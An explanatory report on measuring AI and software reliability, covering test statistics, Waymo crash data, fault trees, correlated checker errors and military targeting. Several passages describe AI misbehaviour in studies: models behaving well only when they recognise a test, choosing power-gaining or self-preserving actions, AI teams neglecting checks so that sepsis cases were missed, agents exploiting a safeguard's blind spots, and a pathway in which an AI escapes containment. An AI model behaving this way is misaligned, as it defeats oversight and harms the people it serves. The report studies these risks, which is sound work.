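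Software has a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out and a frozen network gives the same output whenever it gets the same input and random draws. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that the randomness comes from the inputs. The faults are there from the start, but inputs arrive in an irregular order, so failures occur irregularly too. If a program mishandles one input in 10,000, it will fail about once in 10,000 uses, whether or not anyone knows which input is at fault. Testers therefore don't need to open the black box to estimate this rate, as long as they can recognise a failure.

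### How many examples are enough

The simplest guarantee in learning theory comes from a framework called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner picks a rule from a finite set H, and the rule gets all m training examples right. The examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases the rule will face later. The designer wants to know how likely it is that the rule is still wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases.

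1. A bad rule gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε. It gets all m right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all m examples right is below |H| × e^(−εm).
3. To keep this chance to at most δ, the designer needs m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a million rules, an error of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives (13.8 + 3.0) / 0.01, or roughly 1,700 examples. A billion rules would need only about 2,400, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules.

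For a large network, even the logarithm is enormous. If each of Qwen3-32B's 32 billion weights takes up 16 bits, the formula requires about 35 trillion examples. Networks usually do well on new cases after training on far fewer examples than the formula requires, so the bound is of little use for them. But a designer can test the finished network on examples that were not used in training. Only one rule then needs to be assessed, so ln|H| is zero, and 300 correct answers in a row are enough for the same guarantee.

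Marino and Tamburrini object that such guarantees do not rule out disaster in the remaining cases. Two braking systems could each be wrong in 1 per cent of situations, one by braking slightly too hard for speed bumps and the other by speeding up when a cyclist appears in the rain. The same bound would apply to both. Marino and Tamburrini add that designers often cannot check the assumptions behind the bound. For example, some training pictures of tigers may be mislabelled, and nobody can define "tiger" exactly enough to establish that the set of rules contains a good approximation.

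Designers can partly answer the objection by counting disastrous errors separately. But disasters are rarer than errors in general, so it takes more trials to show that their rate is low. If a designer wants no more than one disaster in 10,000 cases, 300 correct answers are far too few to show that the system meets that limit.

### The rule of three

A short calculation gives the number of trials required. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n of them without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

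- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n

A system with a failure rate above 3/n has a more than 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in n trials. So 30,000 trials without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 10,000. One failure in the run raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

Some industries want far lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets this requirement takes three billion failure-free hours. That is about 342,000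 years of continuous running for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the average wait for a single failure would be 114 years. They also considered saving time by extrapolating from how quickly the failure rate drops as programmers remove bugs. For six experimental programs, the trend implied that finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. They concluded that developers of such software must either accept a lower reliability target or give up trying to demonstrate reliability by experiment.

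Their argument has an exception for systems that rarely have to act and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, a system failing at the same target rate would be expected to fail once in about 16 months of testing. Some emergency shutdown systems might qualify, but a network that processes camera images many times a second does not.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 such hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before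 giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

A strong prior belief in the software's reliability would reduce the testing needed, but that belief needs evidence too. If a company's development method has succeeded in all ten projects so far, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance of success in the next project at 11/12, far below the certainty required. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way of validating ultra-high dependability in complex software, and that a team which achieved it would not know until after a great deal of use. They suggested designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't have to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for instance, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

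*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisits its authors' earlier work and argues that the basic message still holds. It says cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible, but has moved the doubt to the simulator and the program that checks the results. It also denies that the earlier work set a universal limit, because what people can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

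These arguments from the 1990s were about ordinary written software, so they give no special reason to distrust learned systems. However, engineers can read the code of a small written program as well as test it, and they have much less besides tests to rely on when the program is a large network.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the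 same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate such safety levels by test driving before release.

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles. In its main comparison with human drivers, Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and covers the cities where it has driven most.

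| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Detecting this difference does not require Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths and the difference is much larger than 20 per cent.

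Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own estimate of which crashes would normally lead to a police report. It counted 64 over about 50 million driverless miles and titled its article *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. It is still the right benchmark for asking what happens when robotaxis replace the driving people do now.

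Most of this evidence became available only after Waymo began carrying passengers, so it could not have justified the first driverless rides. Those had to depend on simulations, supervised driving and engineering judgement. Kalra and Paddock expected this problem and recommended pilot studies, with rules that regulators would revise as results came in.

### The freeway restriction

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another was filmed trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California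 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

This does not contradict the 82 per cent figure, because the human benchmark behind it excludes freeways. Anyone who used that figure to judge freeway driving ignored distribution shift. Freeways have higher speeds and different kinds of closures, and police control traffic on them in ways a car rarely encounters on city streets.

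A system's average failure rate can also be low even if it fails every time in a particular situation. If a car met a certain type of road closure once in a million miles and drove into it every time, its record over 271 million miles would contain only 271 such errors. Waymo's crash statistics would include only those that led to a collision.

The incidents alone do not give a failure rate for freeways, though. The department would also need to know how many closures the cars had handled correctly and how often human drivers make the same mistake. The three cars on Route 101 entered the same closure, presumably running the same software, so their errors are closer to one failure than to three independent ones. But the department did not need an exact rate to see a recurring fault that could kill road workers, and restricting freeway driving left the company's city service running.

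### Prescribing acne treatment in Utah

Medical pilots usually have far fewer trials. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a scheme that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

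Suppose the physicians find nothing wrong with any of the first 100 prescriptions. By the rule of three, the system's error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. If all 500 are flawless, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. This would be good evidence that the system is not grossly unreliable. If it got one prescription in 50 wrong, the chance of 500 flawless prescriptions would be about one in 24,000.

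A run of 500 patients without an error would establish almost nothing about rare harms. If the system overlooked a dangerous allergy in one patient in 10,000, it would still have a 95 per cent chance of treating 500 patients without making that mistake. An error rate of 0.6 per cent would mean 600 wrong prescriptions among 100,000 patients. Ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take 30,000 flawless cases.

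Whether the system is judged "flawless" also depends on the reviewers. A physician who sees the system's recommendation first may approve it too readily, as the radiologists with AI suggestions did. Physicians could reduce this problem by writing their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the system's choice.

The pilot's main protection against disaster is that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a wrong choice can do. This answers Marino and Tamburrini's objection better than testing a few hundred more patients would. The weekly checks add evidence slowly. If a sample of 20 a week showed no errors for a year, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 0.3 per cent, provided that the system stayed the same.

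### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Language models receive so many requests that even a very low failure rate produces failures. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent by the rule of three, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing.

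One method uses the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a single response to it will show the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a query 9,999 times in 10,000 and shows the behaviour once, it would almost certainly pass an ordinary test with that query, but the query's elicitation probability is one in 10,000. The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as a developer tries more queries, and the method extrapolates that rise to larger numbers of queries.

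The mathematics comes from extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a century of records. In this made-up example, the developer has 1,000 test queries.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
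| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

The number of zeros halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. More generally, the method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. They assumed that the highest scores follow the Gumbel distribution, one of the three patterns that extreme values can follow.

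In the main experiment, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability of eliciting a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and their base versions. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer.

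The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86 per cent. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

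The researchers also tested whether a business customer's instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would lead it to choose actions that gained it power or kept it running. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases a developer would care about most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the error was 14 points. The test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently with a real task and real tools.

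The total risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 per cent.

This method improves on counting failures because developers can use it to anticipate behaviour that has not yet appeared. But the researchers checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. The line also depends on only ten scores, so a different set of test queries could give a different forecast. Developers must also decide in advance which behaviour to measure, so the method would not have predicted a surprise such as emergent misalignment.

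### When a measured rate carries over

A failure rate measured in tests applies to later use only if the tests resemble that use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, because the sites use it differently. The tests must also be independent. A car that correctly classifies all 3,000 pictures its camera takes in 100 seconds has passed something closer to one test than to 3,000. Marino and Tamburrini argue that assuming test examples are representative is as hard to justify as scientific induction in general. They may be right as a matter of philosophy, but a company can still do much better than guess, for instance by drawing its tests from records of recent use.

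Records of past use are less helpful against an adversary. If one input in a million makes a system fail, ordinary users will come across it about once in a million uses, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Jones and colleagues studied people trying to misuse a model, but unlike real attackers, those people did not adapt their queries to the model's answers.

The system must also behave the same way whether or not it is being tested. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly in the test environment and quickly outside it, so more tests of the same kind would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Language models can sometimes recognise a test too. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing 3,000 tests that it recognised puts no limit on its failure rate in ordinary use.

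Finally, the system must stay the same, but most developers keep changing theirs. Strictly speaking, every update resets the count of failure-free trials to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the new one could be. Only a long run without failures after the fix can restore full confidence.

Some of the earlier evidence usually still applies after a system changes. If engineers change one part of a program and can show that the change does not affect the rest, much of the old record still counts. This is harder to show for a neural network, because further training can change all its weights. Developers can rerun their old tests on the new version, which should detect common failures but not those too rare to have appeared in earlier tests. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list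 for safety engineers, reports that researchers have extended the statistics of road testing to cover changes in a car or its use. Strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after a safe record still depends heavily on how much confidence people could justify beforehand.

More frequent updates leave less time to establish how often each version fails. To show that a version fails less than once in a million uses, a company needs 3 million uses without a failure. If it replaces the version after five hours, as Cursor can with Composer, it would need 10,000 uses a minute to reach that total by the time the version is replaced.

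## Models of how failures combine

Before relying on a system, people need to know more than how often it errs, because safeguards catch some of its errors. Nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate the risk of an accident by splitting the accident into smaller events, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first to use it on a large scale.

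### Fault trees and event trees

Suppose a hospital lets a learned system set drug doses, and a second program, the checker, blocks any dose that looks dangerous.

A fault tree starts with the accident and works back to its causes. Here the accident is that a patient receives a dangerous dose. That requires the system to order one and the checker to let it through, so the analyst joins these two events with an AND gate. The checker might let a dose through either because it is offline or because it wrongly approves the dose, so the analyst joins those two causes with an OR gate. If the checker is offline 0.4 per cent of the time and wrongly approves 0.6 per cent of dangerous doses, it misses about 1 in 100. Suppose the system orders a dangerous dose once in 1,000 decisions. If the two failures are independent, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities, which gives one accident in 100,000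 decisions.

An event tree starts with a fault and follows it forwards, branching at each safeguard. In a million decisions, the system orders 1,000 dangerous doses, and the checker blocks 990 of them and misses 10. The analyst could add a branch for whether a nurse notices the mistake. Its probability must be the chance that a nurse catches a dangerous dose the checker has passed, which may be lower than usual if nurses trust the checker.

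### One cause, two failures

Now suppose that ordinary doses are dangerous for patients with a certain rare kidney disorder, and that neither program's training data included such patients. They account for 100 of the 1,000 dangerous orders, and the checker approves all 100. It still catches 99 per cent of the other 900.

| In a million decisions | Independent failures | A tenth of errors shared |
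|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed because of the shared gap | 0 | 100 |
| Missed for other reasons | 10 | 9 |
| Patients harmed | 10 | 109 |

The harm occurs about eleven times as often, although the system makes no more errors than before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because one circumstance defeats several safeguards at once.

The hospital could easily underestimate how often the checker misses the system's errors. If testers invent dangerous doses, they may find that the checker misses 1 in 100, when it misses almost 11 in 100 of the errors the system really makes. The system makes only one such error in 1,000 decisions, so collecting 100 of them for a test takes about 100,000 decisions.

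### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A checker that is a learned system is likely to share gaps with the system it checks. Developers often train language models on overlapping data by similar methods, so two models can learn the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

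Adding more models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

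Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the joint rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers have error rates of 10 and 5 per cent and their errors are independent, both err together 0.5 per cent of the time. This joint rate rises to about 2.1 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.25. Its maximum is 5 per cent, reached when the worse checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts.

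Taking the second checker from a different family of models may do little to reduce joint failures. When Gorbett and colleagues tried this with 15 open models, using one method of reading the models' internal activations, the average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Joint failures also depended on the models' individual error rates, and a less closely related checker may be less accurate. A hospital choosing a checker should therefore measure joint failures directly instead of assuming that a different supplier provides independence.

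Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", both have made a mistake. This check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

Safeguards can also weaken each other when each one relies on another to catch the problem. If a checker working alone misses 1 error in 100, two equally good and independent checkers should together miss 1 in 10,000. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 1 in 5, together they miss 1 in 25, which is worse than one checker working alone.

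Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar effect among AI agents. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases in the test would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

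With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. The Mythos Preview teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Agents tended to stay within their assigned part of the work.

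Across all the models, a single agent's program caught 24 points more cases than a team's. A statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix reduced the difference to 4 points. This suggests that neglected checking explains most of the gap, although another AI model judged these behaviours from the transcripts and already knew how each run had turned out. The link was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender.

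Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable remedy. All the agents were Claude models building a program together, not monitoring one in use. Still, a designer who adds a third or fourth AI checker should test how the whole group behaves.

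### Pathways to catastrophe

Some researchers have applied fault trees to catastrophes that have never happened. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, consider an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and can overpower humanity. In their tree, a catastrophe requires all of the following:

1. Such self-improvement is possible.
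2. Somebody builds an AI that can begin it.
3. Attempts to contain the AI fail.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Further branches break these conditions down. Containment, for example, can fail because the developers never tried it or because the AI escaped. The model also shows where decisions could reduce the risk, such as a review board's decision to block a dangerous project.

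Barrett and Baum took this structure from published writing on superintelligence and assigned no probabilities. The six conditions may be related, since a careless developer is more likely to neglect both containment and safe goals, so multiplying their probabilities could understate the chance that all six hold. If each condition had an even chance, multiplying would give 1 in 64, but the chance would double to 1 in 32 if those two failures always occurred together.

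In one part of the tree, Barrett and Baum did not know which gates to use, so they labelled them "AND/OR?". Designers could build safety measures into the AI beforehand or correct it while it improves itself. Either kind of measure may be enough on its own, or both may be necessary. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of failing and either is enough, the attempt fails only when both fail, which has a 4 per cent chance. If both are necessary, the chance of failure is 36 per cent. Their main finding is that nobody knows which combination of measures would make such an AI's goals safe.

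Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a procedure for assessing actual systems. An engineer can estimate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates. So assessors instead work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access to the world and the parts of society it could affect. They trace possible harms forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, and estimate each step given the steps before it:

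P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If these probabilities were 50, 1 and 2 per cent, multiplying them would give 1 in 10,000. Assessors draw the inputs from tests, monitoring, comparable events and expert judgement. Because such figures are rarely exact, they choose from six levels of severity and nine broad bands of likelihood, and record their reasons. The assessment produces a report card for the system.

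When assessors still disagree after discussion, the procedure keeps the highest estimate, and each category on the report card shows its worst scenario. This makes a serious danger harder to overlook, but it can hide the combined risk of smaller ones. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 100, but the card would show the same level as for a single scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues present a method and an early version of a workbook, but no findings about how dangerous any particular system is.

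The review by Jackson and colleagues, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compares two newer approaches. Murray and colleagues' approach multiplies how often an attack begins, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does. The starting numbers come from historical data, and experts or language models then use benchmark scores to estimate how much AI would change each one. The other approach uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. For the hospital, a network could represent the common cause directly, with arrows from "kidney disorder" to both the system's error and the checker's.

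Most current models assume their inputs are independent, an assumption the review calls "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating these links takes a lot of data, since 5 inputs form 10 pairs and 10 inputs form 45. The review also says that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe against past catastrophes the way insurers check their flood models against past floods.

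One partial substitute is comparing a model's forecasts with simulated failures. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores AI systems on several risk factors and multiplies the scores. Systems with higher combined scores tended to fail more in contained simulations, with a correlation of 0.57. The combined score is therefore informative but far from a precise forecast, and an AI system may behave differently outside a simulation.

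### Blocking an action on a cautious estimate

The models above estimate risk before anyone uses the system. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the risk of each action just before an agent takes it, and blocking the action if the estimate is too high.

Several theories may fit the evidence but imply different levels of danger. Bengio and colleagues compare these theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' opinions could drown out a correct warning from a minority. Always listening to the most alarmed member would be safe, but it would give too much weight to implausible fears. As a compromise, Bengio and colleagues propose listening to the most alarmed member whose theory is still plausible.

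For example, the hospital might have four theories about how a patient will react to a dose.

| Theory | Plausibility given the evidence | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 8% | 5% |
| D | 2% | 40% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by plausibility, is 1.3 per cent, so a rule that blocked actions above 2 per cent would allow the dose. The cautious rule starts with the most plausible theory and works down, keeping each theory whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of all theories up to and including it. If α is 5 per cent, the rule keeps A, B and C and drops D. The highest chance of harm among the remaining theories is 5 per cent, so the rule blocks the dose.

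Bengio and colleagues proved a guarantee for this rule. Suppose the designer will tolerate a chance of failure δ, and α is less than δ times the true theory's plausibility before any evidence. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate never falls below the true chance of harm, however long the system runs. The observations don't have to be independent, but the list must include the true theory from the start, with a plausibility above zero.

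The guarantee can make the estimate much higher. If the true theory started with a plausibility of 10 per cent and the designer wants 95 per cent assurance, α must be below 0.5 per cent. The rule then keeps theory D as well, and the estimate rises to 40 per cent. In practice, the designer wouldn't know the true theory's starting plausibility either.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. With a very small α, the rule blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the simple average, so the experiment doesn't show a clear practical advantage.

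They list limiting this overcaution as an open problem. Designers would also need fast ways to estimate each theory's plausibility and find the most alarming plausible one before every action. Complete theories of the world are too large for this, so the method would have to work with partial ones. It would also need a way to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event whose probability it can estimate. A neural network would probably make the estimates, and it would make mistakes. An agent might learn to propose the actions whose danger the network underestimates, which would again make the safeguard's failures depend on the system's failures.

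### When the model itself is wrong

Every calculation so far gives the probability of harm on the assumption that the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks, the chance of a mistake in the model may matter more than the number it produces. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

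P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The case where the model is right adds 0.000001 × 0.99, or about one in a million, to the total risk. The case where it is wrong adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the modelled risk. Refining the model until it gives one in a billion would hardly change the total.

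A 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Experts on dangerous technology make serious mistakes too. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb produced 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

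The risk if the model is wrong is much harder to estimate. The 1 per cent in the example is only an illustration, and Ord and colleagues admit that people usually have little idea what this number should be. A mistake could also mean that the risk is lower than the model's estimate, but when that estimate is one in a million, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher.

The best remedy is a second argument that does not rely on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a million. Two safety reports that rely on the same tests or the same experts would reduce the risk much less, because one mistake could undermine both.

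### Choosing between safeguards

Barrett and Baum accept that their model, like all models, is wrong, but think it can still help people understand a risk. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give very different estimates of the total damage and still point to the same safeguard as the one that would prevent the most.

The hospital could improve the checker so that it misses only a tenth as many ordinary errors, improve the dosing system so that it makes half as many errors of every kind, or send all patients with the kidney disorder to a doctor. The table gives the number of patients harmed per million decisions, assuming the doctor makes no dangerous errors.

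| Share of errors due to the shared gap | No change | Better checker | Better dosing system | Doctor for kidney patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 5% | 60 | 51 | 30 | 10 |
| 10% | 109 | 101 | 55 | 9 |
| 20% | 208 | 201 | 104 | 8 |

The hospital doesn't need to know the exact share. As long as it is above about 1 per cent, sending the kidney patients to a doctor prevents the most harm and improving the checker prevents the least. But a model that left out the shared gap would rank the options in the opposite order, so a rough model is useful only if it includes the most important causes.

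A ranking is not enough to decide whether to delegate dosing at all. The hospital would also need good reason to believe that the total harm is below some acceptable limit, and an estimate that leaves out unknown common causes can easily be too low.

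## Lethal decisions: applying the argument to weapons

An army that lets a learned system choose targets faces a harder version of the hospital's problem. The army has less data on failures, its enemy wants the system to fail, and the system's purpose includes killing.

### Autonomous weapons and targeting aids

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The Pentagon adopted nearly this definition in 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and the United Nations guidance described by the legal news site Jurist is similar. Whoever launches the weapon decides what kind of target to look for and where, but may not know which particular target it will hit, or when. A targeting aid only recommends targets, and a person decides whether to attack them.

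An autonomous weapon does not have to involve learning. A drone that dives at any radar signal on a listed frequency is autonomous, but it follows a rule that people can read. Some black boxes are also not autonomous weapons, such as a neural network that marks tanks in satellite images for an analyst to check. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore cover some machines with readable rules and leave out some black boxes.

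The Congressional Research Service (2026) says international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The law and policy site Just Security says people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that governments should treat the software that leads from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

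That would make sense if human approval has become a formality. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer who receives 600 recommendations in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each, about as long as the Patriot crew had before it shot down the British Tornado.

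### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

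Most of the information about the causes comes from officials who described an internal Pentagon inquiry to American reporters. Lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), relayed American accounts of the errors that led to a strike on an Iranian primary school. Years earlier, the US military had classified the site as a military facility. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, relied too heavily on Maven, a targeting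 aid made by Palantir. They had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets.

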